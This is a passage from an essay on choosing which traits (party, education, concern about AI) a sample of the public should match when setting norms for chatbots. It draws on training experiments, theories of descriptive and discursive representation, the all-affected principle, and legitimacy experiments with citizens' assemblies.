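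The effect may not be proportional, however. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied the mix of two groups' opinions from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 10. They took the opinions from an American survey and compared groups that differed in party, education or religion. They then measured how often the trained model gave each group's answer:

agreement with group 1 = answers matching group 1 ÷ answers matching either group

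On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in the training data. If 60 percent of the training examples reflected one party's opinions, more than 60 percent of the model's matching answers would too. This remained true when the researchers compared the full probabilities, so it was not only a result of models always giving their most probable answer. The exaggeration was much weaker when the models reasoned before answering. On questions not covered in training, changing the mix had the most effect between 30 and 70 percent, the range in which most poorly matched samples would fall.

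The training method affected the exaggeration more than the trait or the model did. It also affected whether a balanced sample could later correct a leaning from earlier training. When Liu and colleagues trained a model to imitate example answers, a balanced set removed an existing political leaning. With DPO, a balanced set left the leaning mostly unchanged, and removing a strong leaning required a clear majority of examples from the other side. A company that first trains a model on a skewed group may therefore need more than a well-matched sample to correct the skew.

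These experiments exaggerate the differences between groups because they assign each group's majority answer to all its members. Suppose 55 percent of Democrats and 45 percent of Republicans say yes to a question. Raising the share of Democrats in a real sample from 40 to 60 percent would raise the share of yes answers only from 49 to 51 percent. In Liu and colleagues' training data, the same change would raise the share of yes answers from 40 to 60 percent.

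They also kept only questions on which the two groups' majorities disagreed, so the results can't rank the traits by importance. The number of such questions (200 for party, 156 for education and 104 for religion) is weak evidence of their relative importance, and is consistent with the evidence that party matters most on questions of public policy.

No published study appears to have varied only the dimension on which a sample is matched. To do that, researchers would need to draw several equally large samples from one pool, match one on demographic traits, another on politics and another on concern about AI, and then elicit and combine their answers in the same way. Kirk, Ali, Liu and their colleagues changed how many people of a given kind took part, which can show that a trait matters but not which traits a company should match. PRISM can't support the full comparison because its survey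 didn't record political views. The data collected by Ali and colleagues include age, gender, ethnicity and politics, so researchers could use them for part of the comparison, but not to test matching on concern about AI or lived experience.

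## Which reasons besides accuracy bear on the choice?

The error formula implies that a trait cannot bias an average if the groups it separates give the same answers. Suppose men and women agree completely about whether a chatbot may give its opinion on abortion. An assembly of 40 men would then make the same recommendation as a balanced one, and an organiser interested only in accuracy could leave gender out of the quotas. Many people would still object to the all-male assembly, some because they believe women have a right to take part in the decision whatever they would have said, and others because they wouldn't trust the result.

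A quota adopted for such reasons can make an assembly less accurate. If a minority makes up 5 percent of the population, its proportional share is two of 40 places, but the organiser might give it six so that its members aren't isolated. If their views differ from everyone else's by 25 points, the extra places move the assembly's average by 2.5 points, which is small compared with the typical chance error of nearly 8 points for a panel of this size. A company running a survey can avoid this shift by weighting the answers.

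### Being represented by one's own group

Political theorists call representation *descriptive* when representatives share the background of the people they represent, as when a farmer represents farmers. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, argues that disadvantaged groups benefit from descriptive representation in four situations. The argument is mainly about elected legislatures, but much of it also applies to citizens' assemblies.

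A history of mistrust between groups can be a reason for people to be represented by members of their own group. In 1970 Senator Birch Bayh, who supported the Equal Rights Amendment to the US Constitution, suggested a clearer wording to the women campaigning for it. They rejected it as too weak, and they distrusted Bayh, especially after a young man on his staff reportedly called them "hysterical". Mansbridge thinks that a powerful woman senator might have persuaded them, and that the states would then very probably have ratified the amendment. Nobody can test that, and the strength of the argument varies between groups. Mansbridge cites research by Claudine Gay in which African Americans were more likely to contact an African American representative, but a similar study by Elizabeth Haynes found no such difference for women.

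Descriptive representation also helps when people haven't yet worked out what they want on an issue and parties have taken no position. In 1993 Carol Moseley-Braun, the only Black member of the Senate, noticed an amendment renewing a patent on a design that featured the Confederate flag, and persuaded enough senators to change their votes to defeat it. Nobody had campaigned on the patent, so voters could not have chosen senators based on their views about it. Rules for chatbots may be similar, since most people have never had a reason to decide what those rules should be.

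The other two situations arise from past subordination. If the law once barred a group from voting, its absence from a governing body can sustain the belief that its members are unfit to govern. Seeing members of the group in office can change that belief, and Mansbridge cares more about this effect on advantaged groups than about the excluded group's image of itself. Members of the group may also regard decisions as more legitimate when people like them took part. Neither benefit depends on what the representatives recommend, so these are the clearest reasons for a quota even when it wouldn't change the sample's answers.

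Critics of giving groups their own representatives ask where it would stop, and whether left-handed people and redheads need representatives too. Mansbridge answers that it depends on whether the body is deliberating or voting. When members deliberate, they need someone from every group with a relevant perspective, which would include left-handed people if the subject were the design of surgical instruments. When they vote on conflicting interests, each interest should have votes in proportion to the number of people who share it.

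Mansbridge expects disadvantaged groups to need several representatives in practice, even though one left-handed member, for example, could in theory tell the others all they need to know about left-handed people. Several representatives can develop ideas together, find the confidence to voice an unpopular view and spread out over subcommittees. They can also disagree with one another, which shows everyone else that the group has more than one opinion.

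These arguments apply much less to a survey. Mansbridge holds that descriptive representation matters far more for deliberation than for adding up preferences, and the 1,000 participants in a chatbot survey never meet or deliberate. Their presence may still have symbolic value.

### Two objections to resemblance

Mansbridge thinks the most serious drawback of such quotas is that they encourage *essentialism*, the assumption that all members of a group share an identity that nobody else can share. If only women can represent women, it seems to follow that any woman can represent all women, whatever her politics or race, and that no woman can represent men. There is good reason to worry about this, because in the rating studies people in the same demographic group agreed only slightly more than people picked at random.

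Mansbridge replies that the case for a quota should rest on a group's history, not its nature. An organiser could ask whether the usual selection process gives the group fewer places than chance would, whether its members think they can speak for themselves, and whether dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult for them to do so. If all the answers are yes, the group is a good candidate, but only until the barriers disappear. Mansbridge therefore preferred flexible arrangements to permanent quotas. In *“A Contingent ‘Yes’” Revisited* (2023), she is "far more sanguine" about some quotas outside the United States because of research on gender quotas in OECD countries. Permanence is less of a problem for citizens' assemblies, because each new assembly can have new quotas.

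The political theorist Hanna Pitkin raised a different objection in *The Concept of Representation* (1967). She argued that representing people means acting for them, and that someone can resemble them closely without doing so. Mansbridge agrees and cites New Hampshire as evidence. In the early 1970s it had more women legislators than any other state, but most of them did not see themselves as acting for women. Many were older homemakers with little interest in a political career, and the legislature paid $200 a year.

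Pitkin's objection limits what an assembly member can claim. A legislator who neglects constituents may lose the next election, but a member chosen by lot has no constituents and never stands for election. A member without a degree can tell the assembly how a proposal looks to someone like them, but has no mandate to speak for everyone without a degree or to accept a compromise for them.

### Everyone whom a decision affects

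Setting quotas requires choosing a population to match. Governments usually choose their own citizens or residents, but a chatbot's users live in many countries. An alternative is the *all-affected principle*, which Fung and Gray define as the view that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Warren (2017), in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, traces its appeal to the basic democratic intuition that people want a say in decisions that significantly affect their lives, because otherwise they are subject to forces they can hardly control.

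People who want more public participation in AI appeal to the same idea. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign for public deliberation in AI governance, wants everyone affected by a community's decisions about AI to inform those decisions. In the August 2026 essay *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, Landemore asks Anthropic to open the next revision of Claude's constitution to "the people who live with its consequences". Those people include non-users, since such documents also guide a model in choosing between helping a user and protecting someone the user might harm.

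Robert Goodin showed in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) why the principle is hard to apply. Who is affected depends on what is decided, which depends on who decides. Suppose an assembly is deciding whether a bail program may use juvenile records. Allowing their use affects defendants who committed offences as teenagers, while forbidding it may affect shopkeepers whom a released defendant robs. The organiser has to invite people to the assembly before it decides, so both groups need a place.

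The assembly might also have chosen a different rule or subject, which would have affected other people. Goodin concludes that the only consistent version of the principle includes everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which gives virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything. Goodin is willing to accept this as an ideal, but an organiser cannot use it to decide whom to exclude.

Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, rejects both the original principle and this expanded version. He would include only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions that a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. Warren's word "significantly" limits the group differently, by excluding people with little at stake.

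Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle, and the Weighting of Votes*, argue instead for weighting each person's vote by how much the decision affects them. Suppose a rule strongly affects 10 percent of people, and 30 percent of them support it, compared with 60 percent of everyone else. Overall support is 57 percent if everyone counts equally, 52.5 percent if strongly affected people count three times, and 49 percent if they count five times. The outcome could therefore depend on the weight someone chooses, and the people with the most at stake have the strongest self-interested reasons to argue for a high one.

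### Representing discourses instead of people

Dryzek and Niemeyer (2008), in *Discursive Representation*, avoid having to identify the right population by allocating places to discourses. A *discourse* is a shared way of understanding an issue, with its own assumptions about who can act, what motivates them and what counts as common sense. Their examples for economic issues include market liberalism, social democracy, sustainable development and antiglobalisation. They recommend the approach especially for international questions, which have no clearly bounded group of citizens.

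The proposal also avoids some of the essentialism of group quotas, since women or Black people may subscribe to different discourses. A single person may also subscribe to more than one. For example, a government employee may prefer one party's programme on moral grounds but vote for another because they fear the first will cut jobs. Their vote reflects only that fear, but a "Chamber of Discourses" could include both ways of thinking.

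Dryzek and Niemeyer would not give each discourse places in proportion to its number of supporters, because an argument can be worth hearing even if few people accept it. The Catholic Church long appointed a devil's advocate to argue against candidates for sainthood, whether or not anyone believed the objections. Proportional places can also distort a discussion, because a group whose members mostly lean one way tends to move further that way as it talks. Minority views may need extra places to counteract this.

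But a chamber like that can't estimate public opinion. Suppose 60 percent of the public subscribes to one discourse, and 25, 10 and 5 percent to three others. Support for a rule is 80 percent in the first group, 40 percent in the next two and 20 percent in the last. Then 63 percent of the public supports the rule, but if each discourse gets 10 of the 40 places, support in the chamber is only 45 percent. The organiser could use the chamber to learn which objections the rule has to address, but should not let it vote on the public's behalf.

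Someone must also decide which discourses exist. Worry about AI gets a quarter of the places if an organiser treats it as one discourse out of four, but two fifths if the organiser splits it into worry about present harms and worry about future catastrophes. Dryzek and Niemeyer think that researchers can reduce but not remove this uncertainty by measuring and describing discourses. Measurement also involves choices, such as the number of opinion groups in Collective Constitutional AI.

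### Whether outsiders accept the result

Organisers may also choose dimensions so that people who did not take part will accept the outcome. Germann (2025), in *Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs*, tested this in an online experiment with 1,308 Irish adults in late 2022. Respondents read about a plan to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week, gave their opinion of it, and then read one of six accounts of how parliament made its decision.

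In one account, parliament decided alone. In the others, it first consulted a randomly selected assembly. The assembly either closely mirrored the population or had a surplus, of 5 or 20 percentage points, of graduates or of people who disagreed with the reader about the plan. All the accounts were written so that parliament and any assembly went against the reader's wishes, because people tend to accept a decision they like however it was made.

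The table shows how much fairer and more acceptable readers found the decision than when parliament decided alone.

| Assembly | Gain in perceived fairness | Gain in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Mirrors the population | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 5 points too many graduates | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 5 points too many people who disagree with the reader | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 20 points too many graduates | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| 20 points too many people who disagree with the reader | −0.01 | −0.01 |

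The largest gain, 0.17, is about 60 percent of a standard deviation. A surplus of 5 points removed roughly half or more of that gain, and a surplus of 20 points of people on the other side of the question eliminated it. Graduates reacted to a surplus of graduates much as other people did. For each reader, the decision was the same regardless of the assembly's composition, so composition affected acceptance without changing the result.

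Germann concludes that organisers should always include people's views on the policy among the traits they match. The evidence for preferring this to a demographic quota is weaker than the table suggests, because a surplus of people with one opinion always put the study's readers at a disadvantage, while a surplus of graduates did not necessarily do so. Readers were also told the exact size of the surplus, which the public rarely learns about a real assembly.

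The experiment also implies a standard that is hard to meet. In an assembly of 40, a surplus of 5 percentage points is two people. If the public is evenly divided, a perfectly random draw of 40 people will deviate from an even split by at least that much about 64% of the time. An exact quota of 20 places for each side would prevent this, but it would also fix the initial balance of opinion on the question at issue. A looser quota of 18 to 22 places for each side would still allow a 5-point surplus.

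A survey experiment about a real assembly found weaker effects. In 2022 Luxembourg's government convened 60 people to discuss climate policy. While they were meeting, researchers surveyed 2,250 residents and told most of them one of six true facts about the members. For example, 80 percent of members were satisfied with the government, compared with 60 percent of the population, and 43 percent found politics very interesting, compared with 24 percent. The only fact that described a good match was that Luxembourg nationals made up 53 percent of both the assembly and the population.

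Respondents then rated from 0 to 10 how likely they were to accept the recommendations of such an assembly. The average was 6.2 among those given no fact, and none of the six facts changed it significantly. These results probably differ from the Irish ones partly because the assembly hadn't yet recommended anything, so nobody was on the losing side.

Facts that went against people's earlier opinions seemed to matter more. Some respondents had been unwilling, months earlier, to commit to accepting an assembly's conclusions. Among these *participation sceptics*, learning that the assembly's share of nationals matched the population's raised acceptance from 5.9 to 6.4, while learning of a poor match made no clear difference. Among people who had been willing, acceptance fell when they learned that the assembly had too few less educated members, too many government supporters or too many people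 with pro-climate views. Four of the twelve comparisons showed significant differences, when chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. The overall pattern is therefore probably real, but any single result could be due to chance. Because only one fact described a good match, the sceptics may have been reacting to the subject of nationality rather than to the good match.

*It's Not Just the Taking Part That Counts* (Pow, van Dijk and Marien, 2020) offers one explanation of why an assembly's membership might matter. It found that people like participants better than politicians because they see participants as more like themselves. But in Luxembourg, good news about a respondent's own group did not clearly raise acceptance. The largest reaction came from highly educated people who learned that the assembly had too few less educated members. Their acceptance was 0.94 points lower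 than that of highly educated people who were given no fact.

Participants in the conjoint experiments cared more about a candidate's party and climate concern than about any demographic trait, so "people like me" may also mean people who think like me. If so, an organiser who wants public acceptance has reason to match on attitudes as well as education, even when matching on neither would change the recommendations.

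### Who chooses the dimensions?

These reasons can support different lists of dimensions, so someone has to choose between them. When the norm concerns a chatbot, the company that makes it usually chooses. Frazier (2026), in *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, objects that a few employees with unrepresentative views and experiences write the documents that shape how models behave. Frazier and a working group of scholars and practitioners want research on who should select a model's values and what could give any process the authority to bind a private company.

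They also ask who should decide how to handle disagreement, and choosing the dimensions is partly a decision about how to handle it. If a company matches its sample on political party, it treats the balance between the parties as something the norm should reflect. Otherwise, that balance depends on who volunteers.

Landemore's plan would begin with a worldwide consultation through the AI platforms, which could produce a draft within months. Online deliberation would follow, then local and national assemblies, and finally a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace the draft. Landemore concedes that a huge but unrepresentative group would have limited legitimacy, but replies that men wrote most early democratic constitutions without women, and that later generations corrected the exclusion. This is a good reason not to wait for a perfect sample, but only if the later assemblies have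 real power to overrule the first draft. In the first stage, AI companies would also still control the platforms used to reach people.

Even a careful company has a conflict of interest when it chooses which dimensions its sample should match. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, argue that safety evaluators cannot reassure a rival when AI companies engage them and define the thresholds they use. They call for a citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. The same argument applies to samples, because a company whose volunteers include too many fans of chatbots could still truthfully advertise its sample as matched on age, sex and region.

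A public authority can convene the assembly instead. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* describes how Snohomish County, in Washington State, asked 40 randomly selected residents how local government should use AI. Over three weekends, the residents approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations. The county also has an interest in the answer because it uses AI, but residents can vote out officials who rig the selection of participants.

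Citizens could also choose the dimensions themselves. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a forum post, suggests that assemblies could set limits for officials in advance and later review whether institutions had acted legitimately. An assembly could likewise approve a list of dimensions before recruitment begins and check afterwards whether the organiser kept to it. But whoever selected that assembly would need dimensions to do so, which leads back to Goodin's circle.

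Organisers can't settle which dimensions to match by asking another sample, because that sample would also need dimensions to match. They have to rely on an authority that people already accept, such as an elected government or a treaty. Mansbridge, for example, argues that a treaty guaranteeing an Indigenous people representation should prevail regardless of that people's share of the population, provided it doesn't violate human rights. A company has no comparable authority, but it can announce which dimensions it will match, and why, before it recruits anyone. It can also ask participants about traits it did not match and publish the anonymised answers, so critics can reweight them and see whether the norm changes.
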